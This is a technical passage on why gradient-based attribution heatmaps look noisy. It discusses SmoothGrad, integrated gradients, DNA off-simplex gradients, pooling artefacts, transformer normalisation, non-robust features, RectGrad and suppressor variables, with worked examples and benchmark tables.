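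The original evidence for SmoothGrad is visual. Smilkov and colleagues inspected a random sample of 200 images and judged SmoothGrad's maps more coherent than those of the plain gradient or integrated gradients, especially for objects on a uniform background. They also found that adding noise to the training images produced cleaner maps, which suggests that some of the speckle comes from roughness in the learned function. But they call their explanation a conjecture and mention that random noise might simply affect some textures more than others.

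Later measurements give SmoothGrad mixed support. Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, measured faithfulness on ResNet-50 by adding pixels in order of relevance, removing them in the same order, and subtracting the second result from the first. SmoothGrad scored 0.23 and the plain gradient 0.18. Myana and colleagues compared SmoothGrad with integrated gradients on six image networks. On every network, SmoothGrad's maps overlapped more with the outlines of objects, but integrated gradients scored better on all three tests that add or remove pixels.

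That comparison doesn't show whether averaging made the gradient worse, because it leaves out the plain gradient. Some of the gap could also arise because integrated gradients multiplies each gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline, a step the SmoothGrad formula doesn't include.

### Flat stretches of the integration path

Integrated gradients were meant to handle saturation, where a function flattens out. But the path from the baseline to the input still crosses the flat region, and the method adds up the gradients there too.

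Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, measured how much this matters. They split the path at the point where the class score had completed 90% of its rise and computed pixel scores separately for each part. They compared the sizes of the two sets of scores using the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared scores. They also removed pixels from most to least relevant and in the reverse order, and measured the area between the two curves. A larger area means a better ranking, and an area of zero means the ranking is uninformative.

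| Network | Share of path before the split | Size of scores after the split, relative to before | Removal test, before the split | Removal test, whole path | Removal test, after the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 28% | 2.48 | 0.284 | 0.249 | 0.157 |
| ResNet-50 | 38% | 1.77 | 0.171 | 0.146 | 0.088 |
| VGG-19 | 49% | 1.73 | 0.142 | 0.128 | 0.081 |

On Inception-v3, the last 72% of the path produced only 10% of the rise in output, but its scores were about two and a half times as large as those from the first 28%. Completeness allows this because it restricts only the sum of the scores. Suppose two features move from 0 to 1, and over the last 70% of the path their gradients are 5 and −5. The output doesn't change over that part of the path, but one feature gains a score of 3.5 and the other −3.5.

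Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, found gradients of this kind in photographs. In one of their plots, the output barely changes after the first 30% of the path, but the gradients remain large. They report, using a photograph of a house finch as an example, that the gradients at different steps tend to correlate, so the resulting scores are less likely to cancel out than if the gradients pointed in unrelated directions.

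This correlation is evidence against shattering as the main cause of noise in integrated gradients. If the gradients along a path were white noise, averaging them over the 200 steps that Miglani and colleagues used would reduce them to about 7% of their size. Path noise accumulates because irrelevant gradients are similar from step to step.

Flat stretches explain only some of the noise. Leaving them out improved the removal test by 11% to 17%, but scores from the flat part alone still did better than zero, so they contain some information about the drivers. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) shows that the gradient from a single point, 2% of the way along the path, can give a clear map by itself, though only for one picture. Kapishnikov and colleagues list other possible causes, including a strongly curved function, too coarse an approximation of the integral and a poor baseline.

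Several methods change the path to avoid flat or irregular regions. *IG2* (2024) builds the path from the model's gradients. Guided integrated gradients moves only the pixels with the smallest gradients at each step, typically the lowest 10%. Kapishnikov and colleagues, who developed this method, report that it beat related methods in nearly every experiment.

Myana and colleagues got less favourable results for guided integrated gradients. On all six of their networks, it had less estimated noise than the standard method, but overlapped less with the objects and did worse in two of the three pixel tests. They suggest that steering around steep regions discards useful signal along with the noise. They were comparing it with their own method, entropy-regularised integrated gradients, so an independent comparison would carry more weight.

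The noise also depends on which output is explained. Miglani and colleagues explained the raw class score. Explaining the probability p instead multiplies the gradient by p(1 − p), if we ignore the terms for other classes. This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so it suppresses noise from the flat part only if p is close to 0 or 1 there.

### Gradients that point off the data in DNA

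One-hot DNA has a source of noise that photographs lack. The four numbers at each position always add up to 1, so every real sequence lies on a flat surface, called a simplex, within the space of possible inputs. Training and test sequences both lie on this surface, so a network can be very accurate regardless of its output elsewhere. But the gradient still includes the slope off the surface, in the direction where all four numbers rise together, even though no DNA sequence can change that way.

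The part of the gradient that points off the surface is the same for all four bases and equals their average. Subtracting the average removes it:

g′ₐ = gₐ − ¼ Σ_b g_b

Here gₐ is the gradient for base a, and the sum runs over A, C, G and T. Suppose their gradients at one position are 0.9, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4. The average is 0.6, so the corrected values are 0.3, −0.1, 0 and −0.2. If the sequence has a C there, its gradient-times-input score falls from 0.5 to −0.1. C seemed to support the prediction, but it is slightly worse than the average of the four bases. The correction doesn't change the differences between bases, so the estimated effect of replacing C with A is still 0.4.

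The uncorrected gradient in this example makes an angle of 73 degrees with the surface. In maps from convolutional networks trained on synthetic sequences, 5% to 15% of positions had an angle above 60 degrees, 10% to 20% above 45 degrees, and 20% to 40% above 30 degrees. Networks trained on real measurements of protein binding gave similar results.

A gradient with a completely random direction in four dimensions would point more than 60 degrees off the surface 6% of the time, more than 45 degrees 18% of the time and more than 30 degrees 39% of the time. All three figures fall within the measured ranges. The counts therefore show that training does not reliably keep gradients close to the surface, but not that gradients point away from it more often than chance would predict. Larger random starting weights led to larger off-surface gradients, which is consistent with part of the initial randomness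 surviving where no data can correct it.

The test used synthetic sequences of 200 bases, and those in the positive class contained three to five motifs from a small set, at known positions. It covered four convolutional networks, each trained 50 times from different random weights. Subtracting the average consistently brought the maps closer to the known motifs for plain gradients, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients averaged over several references. At positions with large angles, scores improved inside the motifs and fell in the background.

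The difference can be subtle on a single sequence, partly because many large angles occur at positions with low scores. The correction also does not remove noise along the surface. If the noise is equally strong in all four directions, subtracting the average removes only a quarter of its variance.

Some maps don't need the correction if the right reference is used. Integrated gradients with a reference of all zeros follow a path that lies off the surface until its last point. If the reference is made of background base frequencies instead, the whole path stays on the surface. The changes in the four values at each position, from reference to input, then add up to zero, so the off-surface part of the gradient cancels when the four scores are summed.

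In silico mutagenesis doesn't need the correction either, because every altered sequence is a possible DNA sequence. Yet its plots were still hard to read in Tseng and colleagues' experiment with planted TAL1 and GATA1 motifs, so off-surface gradients can't be the only source of noise in DNA maps.

### Pooling and strides

Convolutional networks shrink an image as it passes through them. Max-pooling does this by dividing the image into small windows and keeping only the largest value in each. During backpropagation, the window's whole gradient goes to the value that was kept. If a two-by-two window receives a gradient of 1, one position gets 1 and the other three get 0, whereas average-pooling would give 0.25 to each. Repeated over the whole image, max-pooling produces a fine checkerboard in the gradient.

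Strides have a similar effect. A filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time covers alternate pixels twice and the rest once, so neighbouring pixels receive gradients from different numbers of filter positions.

Muzellec and colleagues traced this pattern through ResNet-50 by measuring how much of the gradient consists of fine detail. The amount jumped at each max-pooling layer, even in an untrained ResNet-50, so the pattern doesn't depend on anything the network has learned. Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling clearly reduced the amount of fine detail. VGG-16 behaved in the same way. This evidence is unusually direct because the researchers changed the suspected cause and saw the effect change.

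They then filtered the fine detail out of the gradient, a method they call FORGrad. The filtered gradient predicted the effect of small changes to the image almost as well as the original, so the discarded detail contained little information about how the network responds. Faithfulness on ResNet-50 rose from 0.18 to 0.28 for the plain gradient, from 0.24 to 0.31 for integrated gradients and from 0.23 to 0.37 for SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad's large gain suggests that averaging gradients over noisy copies of the image leaves much of the pattern in place. This makes sense for a pattern produced by strides, which favour the same pixels in every copy.

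The improvement is partly to be expected, because Muzellec and colleagues chose how much detail to filter out by maximising the same faithfulness measure, although on different images. Filtering hardly changed the results on a second measure, which tests whether the fall in output after removing random sets of pixels matches those pixels' scores. Muzellec and colleagues argue that this second measure is biased towards maps with fine detail. Filtering also helped less on a vision transformer than on convolutional networks.

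### Attention and normalisation in transformers

Transformers have a different problem when a layer multiplies or divides one quantity that depends on the input by another. For f(x) = x × x at x = 3, the output is 9 and the gradient is 6, so gradient times input gives 18, twice the output. An attention layer contains such a product because it computes a weighted average of vectors called values, and both the weights and the values depend on the input.

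Layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a list of numbers and divides by their standard deviation, has the opposite effect. The numbers 1, 2 and 6 become −0.93, −0.46 and 1.39, and so do 2, 4 and 12. Since scaling all the inputs together leaves the output unchanged, their gradient-times-input scores must add up to zero, even though the output isn't zero. A transformer combines many such layers, so information gets too much relevance along some routes through the network and too little along others.

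*LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) corrects this imbalance without changing the network's predictions. During the backward pass, it treats the attention weights and the standard deviation as constants, so that each product or quotient counts once. Where two branches of the same kind are multiplied together, it halves the gradient of each branch. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) had already identified attention and layer normalisation as the layers that break conservation, and proposed treating the attention weights as constants.

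Mehri and colleagues evaluated the correction on seven image transformers using two tests, in which higher results are better. One measures how well a map picks out the pixels of the labelled object, and the other removes the highest-scoring parts of the image first.

| Method | Object pixels (average precision) | Removal test |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 38.3 | 25.4 |
| Gradient times input | 39.9 | 30.7 |
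| Integrated gradients | 43.3 | 32.1 |
| AttnLRP | 50.4 | 44.9 |
| Gradient times input, corrected | 54.8 | 45.1 |

Without the correction, gradient times input located objects barely better than random scores. It did somewhat better in the removal test, so its poor localization may be partly due to transformers using pixels outside the object.

Mehri and colleagues tested which layers matter most by leaving out one part of the correction at a time on a transformer called EVA2-S. They used a method that also counts the contributions of biases and inner layers. The removal score was 71.7 with the full correction and 48.0 with none. Omitting only the part for layer normalisation reduced it to 49.9, compared with 65.2 for attention. They conclude that layer normalisation is the most important, but their object test doesn't show this. On that test, omitting the part for layer normalisation, attention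 or gating (the multiplication of two branches) lowered the score from 79.4 to between 71.1 and 72.2.

According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, differs in also passing relevance back through the attention weights to the vectors that determined them. This requires passing relevance through the softmax, the function that turns raw attention scores into weights that add up to 1, and AttnLRP doesn't conserve relevance at that step. Two raw scores of 0 become weights of 0.5 each, so the softmax, much like a bias, produces output that its inputs can't account for.

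Holding the attention weights constant avoids this leak, but it ignores how the input determined those weights. A word that matters only because it directs attention to another word would get too little relevance. AttnLRP and the corrected gradient times input had almost the same average removal score, so these results don't show which approach is better.

### Evidence from newer models

None of these measurements come from a model released in 2025 or 2026. The tests by Myana and colleagues date from 2026, but the newest network in their main comparison, MobileNetV4, is from 2024. Averaging over 100 photographs, they found that the output still rises steeply on only one part of the integration path and is flat on either side.

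The imbalance in transformers comes from the arithmetic of their layers, so it should affect gradient times input in any newer model with the same layers. Many recent language models use a simpler normalisation that doesn't subtract the mean, but it still divides by the overall size of the numbers, so the scores cancel in the same way. Off-surface gradients can occur in any network that takes one-hot DNA. The pattern from max-pooling is less relevant to recent transformers, because most of them don't use max-pooling.

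The function a particular network has learned determines how sharply the slope fluctuates near an input and how much of an integration path is flat. Neither can be worked out by arithmetic, so both have to be measured for each new model.

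## When a score is spurious and when it is a true report of the model

Researchers who call a relevance score noise may be applying any of four standards: use, association, stability or expectation. A score is spurious under the use standard if the model doesn't use the feature, which an experimenter can check by changing the feature and watching the output. It is spurious under the association standard if the feature carries no information about the target, the quantity the model is meant to predict. Checking this requires data but no model. A score is spurious under the stability standard if it changes greatly when the input changes negligibly, and under the expectation standard if it surprises the person looking at the map.

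Defining noise as a non-zero score on a feature that isn't a driver applies the standard of use. The others can give different verdicts. Suppose a network tells cats from dogs, and a heatmap gives high scores to four parts of a dog photograph:

| Part with a high score | Does the network use it? | Does it help tell dogs from cats by itself? | Is the score stable? | Would a viewer expect it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
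| Ears, which this network happens to ignore | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wall, from which the network corrects for lighting | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Muzzle, where an invisible change reverses the gradient | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Watermark that appears mostly on dog photographs | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The score on the ears is false, but the score on the watermark is evidence of a real fault in the network. A viewer who judges by expectation would accept the first and reject the second.

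### Can a model depend on scattered pixels?

People often argue that speckle in a heatmap must be noise, because a model that recognises animals cannot depend on pixels scattered over the wall and the floor.

Some of the speckle comes from plotting choices, and some is unstable, meaning it would move if the photograph changed too slightly to see. But a gradient that changes quickly can still be exact at this input, so instability alone doesn't show that a pixel has no effect on the prediction.

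The other premise is false in general. Suppose a linear model gives each of the 150,528 colour values in a photograph a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, in an irregular pattern, and its output is usually near 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Changing one value from darkest to brightest moves the output by only 0.01. But if every value shifts by 1/255 of its range, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, in the direction of its weight's sign, the output rises by 5.9, which is more than enough to change the prediction from dog to cat. The exact gradient map of this model looks like speckle, even though it gives every weight correctly.

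No single pixel drives the prediction, just as in the model that tells day from night by average brightness, so each of these correct scores would count as noise.

Whether real networks work this way is an empirical question. According to *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2019), the hypothesis that they do comes from the original SmoothGrad paper. If it is right, the scattered pixels are crucial to the network's decision, and the noisy map is accurate.

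### Patterns that people do not notice

The best-known evidence that networks use patterns people can't see comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that a person notices nothing but a network gives the wrong answer. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that many of these alterations exploit real regularities in the data. A feature, in their sense, is any function of the whole image rather than a single pixel. With labels y of 1 and −1, and features scaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, a feature f is useful if it correlates with the label:

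E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if some correlation survives the worst alteration δ from an allowed set:

E[min_δ y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful feature that fails this condition is non-robust. The output of the linear model above is an example, because steps of 1/255 can reverse its sign.

Ilyas and colleagues took photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. They altered each one slightly so that a trained network assigned it to another class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the pictures look wrongly labelled, but a new network trained on them classified ordinary test photographs with good accuracy. In one version they chose the new classes at random, so what a person could see in the pictures was almost unrelated to the labels, and the accuracy had to come from the alterations.

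These features are brittle, but Ilyas and colleagues call them highly predictive. They also warn that methods designed to tidy up explanations, such as SmoothGrad, hide patterns that are useful to standard networks. Their relabelling experiment supports this warning only indirectly, because it shows that imperceptible patterns exist and are enough for classification, but not that the specks in a heatmap mark them.

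Later work has qualified the finding. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, built image sets that contained only robust or only non-robust features, and trained networks on them in several ways. They divided each network's accuracy by the accuracy that the same kind of training reached on the original images. These are their results for Tiny-ImageNet, a collection with 200 classes:

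| Training method | Robust features only | Non-robust features only |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, with labels | 0.880 | 0.645 |
| Contrastive, matching altered copies of an image | 0.775 | 0.074 |
| Diffusion, removing added noise | 0.861 | 0.141 |

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. That makes these features less interesting as facts about the pictures, but it hardly changes what a heatmap of a supervised network should show. Such a network reached almost two-thirds of its usual accuracy with non-robust features alone, so a heatmap without them may omit something the network relies on.

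For heatmaps, it matters more that some adversarial examples don't use predictive patterns at all. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these adversarial bugs and attributes them to blind spots in one particular set of weights. If part of the gradient points towards such a blind spot, the network would respond to a change in that direction, even though the pattern carries no information about the class.

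It is also unclear how alien the non-robust patterns are. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests people may miss them because they consist of fine detail spread across the whole image. According to *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), some are small patterns that occur alongside recognisable ones, and so may be easier to interpret than they look.

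### Cleaner maps after adversarial training

Adversarial training teaches a network to resist alterations to images by training it on altered images with their correct labels. By 2019 several groups, including Tsipras and colleagues, had reported that networks trained this way have much cleaner gradient maps. Tsipras and colleagues, among others, also found that standard networks tend to learn features only weakly correlated with the label. Together, these results seem to favour the truthful-map hypothesis, because the standard network, which uses diffuse patterns, has a more speckled map than the robust network, which doesn't.

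But adversarial training also penalises any sharp response to a small change, whether or not the response helps with classification. The maps could become cleaner because useless responses disappear.

In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) found a case that fits this second explanation better. Each of their images has two blocks, one above the other. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a simple line pattern that is the same for both classes. The digit is at the top in half the images and at the bottom in the rest.

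Both standard and adversarially trained networks classified 99.99% of the test images correctly, and blanking out the line pattern left almost every prediction unchanged. Yet the gradients of the standard networks highlighted the line pattern as well as the digit, while those of the adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit. The line pattern contained no clues, so the standard networks' gradients can't have been marking any there.

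When Shah and colleagues put the digit at the top of every image, the standard networks' gradients no longer highlighted the line pattern. They call the original highlighting feature leakage, meaning that the map for one image also highlights places where the digit appears in other images. As with the empty street in the scooter photograph, the gradient measures sensitivity. Even when the digit is at the top, a few strokes added to the lower block could look like a digit, so the network has to respond to changes there.

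They also proved a version of this for a simplified dataset and an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer. If an input has ten blocks and the informative one can be any of the first five, there is an optimal classifier whose gradient is equally large on all five and zero on the other five. Leakage therefore explains relevance only where a driver could have occurred.

Shah and colleagues kept only the pixels with the largest gradients, or only those with the smallest, and trained new networks on what was left. For standard residual networks on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the pixels with the smallest gradients predicted the class better whenever the researchers kept less than 40% of the image. For adversarially trained networks, the pixels with the largest gradients predicted it better. This is evidence against reading the brightest specks as the most informative pixels.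 It is weaker evidence about which pixels the original network used, because a new network trained on the remaining pixels may rely on different patterns.

### A random patch in the corner

Kim and colleagues tried to refute the truthful-map hypothesis. They replaced the top left 10 by 10 pixels of every CIFAR-10 training image with random values and trained a convolutional network on the result. Its test accuracy hardly changed. They then examined the gradient in the inner 8 by 8 pixels of the patch, where the first layer's filters don't overlap with the rest of the picture. The scores there were not zero across the test images, and they concluded that gradient maps can be untruthful.

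Whether the scores on the patch are spurious depends on whether the map is meant to show which pixels carry information about the class or which pixels the network uses. The experiment shows that a map can give scores to pixels that carry no information about the class. But if the exact gradient on the patch is non-zero, the network responds to changes there. To show that the network doesn't use those pixels either, you would have to fill the patch with new random values and find that the class score barely changes.

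Some response to the patch was likely from the start, because a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere and its early layers process the patch like any other part of the picture. Kim and colleagues also used the same patch in every image in their later comparison of attribution methods. A constant patch adds the same amount to a neuron's input, much like a bias, so the network can classify every training image correctly without learning to ignore changes in the patch.

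In a further experiment, Kim and colleagues tested more directly how much the network used the object and the background. They outlined the object in 100 correctly classified images, ten from each class. They then switched off the network's internal activations for either the object or the background, a few at a time in random order, and tracked the gap between the score of the correct class and that of its closest rival. Averaged over 50 random orders, switching off object activations reduced the gap more than switching off background activations. So the background mattered less to the decision, though it may still have had some effect.

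Kim and colleagues also inspected the activations and saw that the network passed on object and background features about equally often. They therefore propose that maps are noisy because networks don't filter out irrelevant features on the way to the output. An irrelevant feature that produces a positive value passes through the ReLU, which lets the gradient flow back along the same path. The evidence for this step is visual, and they left the measurement to future work.

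They also say that noise grows during the backward pass. In Inception-v4, an image-recognition network, the background had small gradients in the late layers and large ones near the input. They attribute this growth to repeated multiplication. Suppose the background's gradient starts at 5% of the object's and grows 1.35 times as much as the object's in each layer. After ten layers, the two are about equal. But multiplication alone would enlarge both gradients and leave their ratio unchanged, so they still need to explain why the background's gradient would grow faster.

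### RectGrad

Kim and colleagues' remedy, Rectified Gradient or RectGrad, removes weak contributions at every layer instead of waiting for the finished map. In ordinary backpropagation, a ReLU neuron with activation aᵢ passes its gradient Rᵢ back whenever aᵢ is positive. RectGrad passes it back only if the product of the two exceeds a threshold τ:

Rᵢ′ = Rᵢ if aᵢ × Rᵢ > τ, and 0 otherwise

The threshold is a percentile of the products in that layer, usually the 98th in the experiments. At the input, the method multiplies the remaining gradient by the feature's value and sets negative results to zero.

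Kim and colleagues illustrate the rule with four neurons whose activations are 3, 2, 1 and 0 and whose gradients are 1, 10, −100 and 1,000. The products are 3, 20, −100 and 0. If the threshold lets only one neuron through, that neuron is the one with a product of 20. The neuron with a product of −100 has the largest effect on the output, but RectGrad discards it because it lowers the score for the class.

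RectGrad put very little relevance on the random patch, as did DeepLIFT, while the other methods in the comparison put noticeable amounts there. Kim and colleagues also deleted pixels from CIFAR-10 according to each method's ranking and retrained the network. The results are areas based on test accuracy, and lower is better in both columns:

| Ranking | Deleting the highest-ranked pixels | Deleting the lowest-ranked pixels |
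|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.556 | 0.444 |
| Input gradient | 0.557 | 0.446 |
| Gradient times input | 0.541 | 0.418 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.552 | 0.393 |
| RectGrad | 0.539 | 0.338 |

The plain gradient did no better than a random ranking. RectGrad's clearest advantage was in identifying pixels that a retrained network can do without. This supports the claim that much of the speckle is uninformative, but because the network was retrained, the test is again one of association.

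Kim and colleagues say that their results don't make all noise irrelevant. Their maps of cabbage butterflies show why a threshold can't determine which scores are spurious. Between the 80th and 90th percentiles, the map includes flowers and grass that may have helped the network. Above the 95th, it shows little more than the spots on the wings. The network is the same in both cases, so whether the flowers look like noise depends on the threshold the experimenter chose.

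### Features that cancel a disturbance

Use and association conflict most sharply when the best possible model needs a feature that is uninformative by itself. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks*, analyse a case with two inputs, building on earlier work by Haufe and colleagues (2014). The first input is the signal plus a disturbance, which they call the distractor, and the second is the disturbance alone:

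x₁ = y + ε, x₂ = ε

To recover the target y exactly, a linear model must give the signal y a total weight of 1 and the disturbance ε a total weight of 0. Only x₁ contains y, so the weight of x₁ must be 1. Both inputs contain ε, so the weight of x₂ must be −1 to cancel it. The model is therefore f(x) = x₁ − x₂.

With a signal of 1 and a disturbance of 3, the inputs are x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 3. Gradient times input, LRP-0, and integrated gradients with a zero baseline all give scores of 4 and −3. The scores add up to the output, 1, as they should. But x₂ has 43% of the total absolute relevance, even though x₂ alone gives no information about y. With a disturbance of 30, the scores are 31 and −30, and the output is still 1.

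The score on x₂ is a true report of the model, because setting x₂ to zero raises the output from 1 to 4. Including x₂ also improves the prediction. If the disturbance has nine times the variance of the signal, x₁ alone explains 10% of the variation in y and x₂ alone explains none, but together they explain all of it.

Suppose y is the severity of a disease, x₁ is a blood marker that rises with both the disease and recent exercise, and x₂ is the amount exercise added to that marker. A doctor who wants to know how the model reached its estimate can learn from the score of −3 that the model subtracted the effect of exercise. A scientist looking for causes might wrongly conclude from the same score that exercise protects against the disease.

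Exercise becomes informative about severity once the marker is known. A marker reading of 4 means a severity of 1 if exercise added 3, and a severity of 4 if it added nothing. The marker is a collider, a variable with two separate causes, and knowing its value creates a statistical link between them. This effect is called collider bias, and *cc-Shapley* (2026) uses it to define suppressors.

Kindermans and colleagues think suppression causes some of the speckle in LRP maps. The disturbance contributes 3 through x₁ and −3 through x₂. These contributions cancel in the model's output, but the map shows each at its own position. If a deep network cancels many disturbances this way, an accurate map of its computation will contain many positive and negative scores that have no net effect.

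Their alternative, PatternAttribution, estimates from data how each input varies with the output and weights the scores accordingly. In the example, it gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. That is the better answer for the scientist, but it hides a feature the model needs. Schwarzenberg and Castle (2020), in *Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients*, added a flat stretch to the same problem. Integrated gradients gave the distractor input a substantial score. PatternAttribution did not, but its scores fell to zero where the function was flat. Their combination of the two methods avoided both problems, if one accepts their premise that an input containing only noise should score zero.

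RectGrad doesn't reliably remove suppressors. With a disturbance of −3, x₁ is −2 and x₂ is −3, and their contributions are −2 and 3. RectGrad's last step deletes the negative contribution, so the map highlights only x₂, the input unrelated to the target.

### Benchmarks that count suppressors as errors

Clark and colleagues designed the images for *XAI-TRIS*, which have planted shapes, to contain suppressors. In one version, they blurred the random background so that neighbouring pixels have similar values. A background pixel next to the shape then carries information about the background underneath the shape, and a network can use that information to distinguish the shape more clearly. In unblurred noise, the pixels are independent and don't provide this information. *EXACT* (2024), a platform for benchmarking explanation methods, describes suppressor pixels in the same way.

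Clark and colleagues blame these suppressors for the attribution methods' poorer results on correlated backgrounds. An edge filter beat nearly all the methods in two of the blurred settings, one where the shapes moved and rotated and one where the class depended on a combination of two shapes. PatternAttribution did well on the linear problem for which its theory holds, but less well on most of the others.

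Suppressors may not explain the whole drop. Clark and colleagues adjusted the strength of the shapes so that the networks reached sufficient accuracy, which gave the moving shapes a weight of 0.575 against unblurred noise but only 0.375 against blurred noise. More importantly, their benchmark counts any relevance outside the shape as an error, even when the map correctly reports that the network used a neighbouring pixel. Removal tests have the opposite bias. Deleting a suppressor changes the output, so a method can do well on these tests by highlighting pixels that the benchmark would count as errors.

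A more recent experiment suggests that some scores depend on neither use nor association. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures in the first version, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. The networks trained on the first version relied on the watermark. Their chance of ranking a random dog above a random cat fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test pictures where the watermark no longer indicated the class.

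Five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and two versions of LRP, nevertheless gave similar results for all three groups of networks. Pixels in the watermark's area scored about twice the image average when the watermark was there and about the average when it wasn't. The watermark's presence explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in these scores, while whether it had been informative or uninformative in training explained only 2% to 3%.

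The researchers then reversed the colour scale, so that 0 meant bright and 1 meant dark, and trained the networks again. The pictures and the accuracy stayed essentially the same, but some methods now gave the watermark less relevance than the rest of the image. Multiplying by the input can produce this reversal. A bright pixel with value 0.9 and gradient g scores 0.9g. On the reversed scale, its value is 0.1 and its gradient is −g, so it scores −0.1g, a ninth of the size, even though the network computes exactly the same function.

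Clark and colleagues conclude that the scores mainly reflect how much a structure stands out in the picture, largely independently of the network. The watermark experiment doesn't fully establish this, because the watermark affected even networks trained without it. Their accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when it covered part of the image in half the test pictures. Networks trained with an uninformative watermark kept their accuracy, but they may have done so by cancelling its effect, as the linear model cancels its disturbance. The researchers used absolute scores, so contributions of 3 and −3 add up to 6 instead of 0. A watermark that the network cancels can therefore look as important in the map as one it relies on.

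## Why people can check a heatmap over a photograph but not over a genome

The argument that people can filter out noise over a photograph but not over a genome comes from Yanez Sarmiento and colleagues, who use it to motivate pruned LRP. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person looking at a photograph recognises the object in it.
2. That person can therefore judge whether the relevance falls on the object, and ignore the rest.
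3. High-dimensional data with unknown ground truth, such as many genome sequences, offer no such object.
4. A reader of such data therefore can't tell the drivers from the noise.

In their abstract, they call this filtering "not feasible anymore" for complex data, but in their introduction they say only that it might not be feasible. They did not test the argument on human readers.

The third premise combines two differences between photographs and genomes, the number of features and whether the answer is known. In the experiments, the photographs had about 150 times as many features as the DNA sequences, so input size can't explain why the DNA maps are harder to read. The difficulty must come from what the reader knows and how the map is laid out.

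### What helps the reader of a photograph

The eye averages neighbouring pixels. If a 224-pixel-wide heatmap is printed 2.5 centimetres across and viewed from 40 centimetres, each pixel covers about a sixtieth of a degree, roughly the finest detail normal eyesight can resolve. Isolated specks fade into their surroundings, while a patch of consistent colour remains visible.

Averaging helps large objects most. If the noise scores are independent with a standard deviation of σ, the average of k of them has a standard deviation of σ/√k. For an object of 32 by 32 pixels, that is σ/32, so an average relevance of 0.09σ per pixel puts the object three standard deviations above the noise. A motif of six bases needs 1.2σ per base to reach the same level. The eye doesn't average this precisely, and noise in neighbouring pixels is often correlated, so the real advantage is smaller.

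Neighbouring pixels are also redundant, so a heatmap can miss half the pixels of a dog and the reader can still recognise the dog. If a heatmap over a genome misses two bases of a six-base motif, the reader is left with a four-base pattern, which occurs by chance at one position in 256 instead of one in 4,096.

Finally, the viewer knows what a dog looks like. Averaging can show that a region has high relevance, but only this knowledge lets the viewer judge whether it is a sensible region for the network to use.

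None of these advantages comes from the scores themselves. Suppose someone scrambles the pixels of every photograph in the same way and rearranges the first-layer weights of a fully connected network to match. The network computes the same outputs as before, and every pixel keeps its relevance score. The Gini index and the result of a removal test don't change, but nobody could read the heatmap.

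### DNA, gene expression, brain signals and long texts

Other kinds of data lack some of these advantages:

| Data | Are neighbouring features related? | Can the map miss some features and stay readable? | What can a reader compare it with? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | Yes | Usually | The object |
| DNA | Yes, within a motif | Rarely | Known motifs |
| Gene expression | No, the order of genes is arbitrary | Sometimes, if genes vary together | Known gene functions |
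| Brain signals | Yes, in time | Usually | Known waveforms and rhythms |
| Long text | Yes, within a sentence | Sometimes | The meaning of the text |

*Deep Motif Dashboard* (Lanchantin, Singh and colleagues, 2016), an early study of saliency maps for DNA, compared motifs to the eyes on a face. The comparison suits a convolutional network, which slides the same small filters along a sequence or across a picture, but it suits a human reader less well. People can use the rest of a face to find the eyes, but the bases around a motif often don't help them find it. Similar colors can also be averaged, since the average of two similar blues is another blue, but there is no average of A and G. A reader can smooth the heights of the letters but still has to read the letters one by one.

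Lanchantin and colleagues used a program for this step. It multiplied the gradient by the input at each position and took the absolute value. Then, in each of 500 sequences per protein, it picked the nine consecutive bases with the highest total. It would pick nine bases from any sequence, even one whose scores were pure noise.

Such a search also becomes less reliable as sequences get longer. For example, a six-base motif might have an average score of σ per base, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise at each base. If the noise is independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero, a sequence of 250 bases will contain an average of 1.7 noise-only windows with a higher total than the motif. A sequence of a million bases will contain about 7,000.

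Gene expression data have no layout. Each feature is the activity of one gene, and the columns could be in any order, so the reader is in the same position as with the scrambled photograph. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Applying interpretable machine learning in computational biology*, explain that researchers commonly use Gene Ontology, a catalogue of gene functions, to test whether the top-ranked genes share a function more often than chance would predict. If 200 of 20,000 genes have some function, the top 100 should include about one of them by chance. Finding eight by chance would happen only about once in 100,000 times. The test averages over genes with related functions, much as the eye averages over neighbouring pixels. But it describes the top genes as a group, so it can miss a single gene that drove the prediction. The result also depends on the attribution method. Chen and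 colleagues cite a study in which different methods chose different top genes for classifying tissues.

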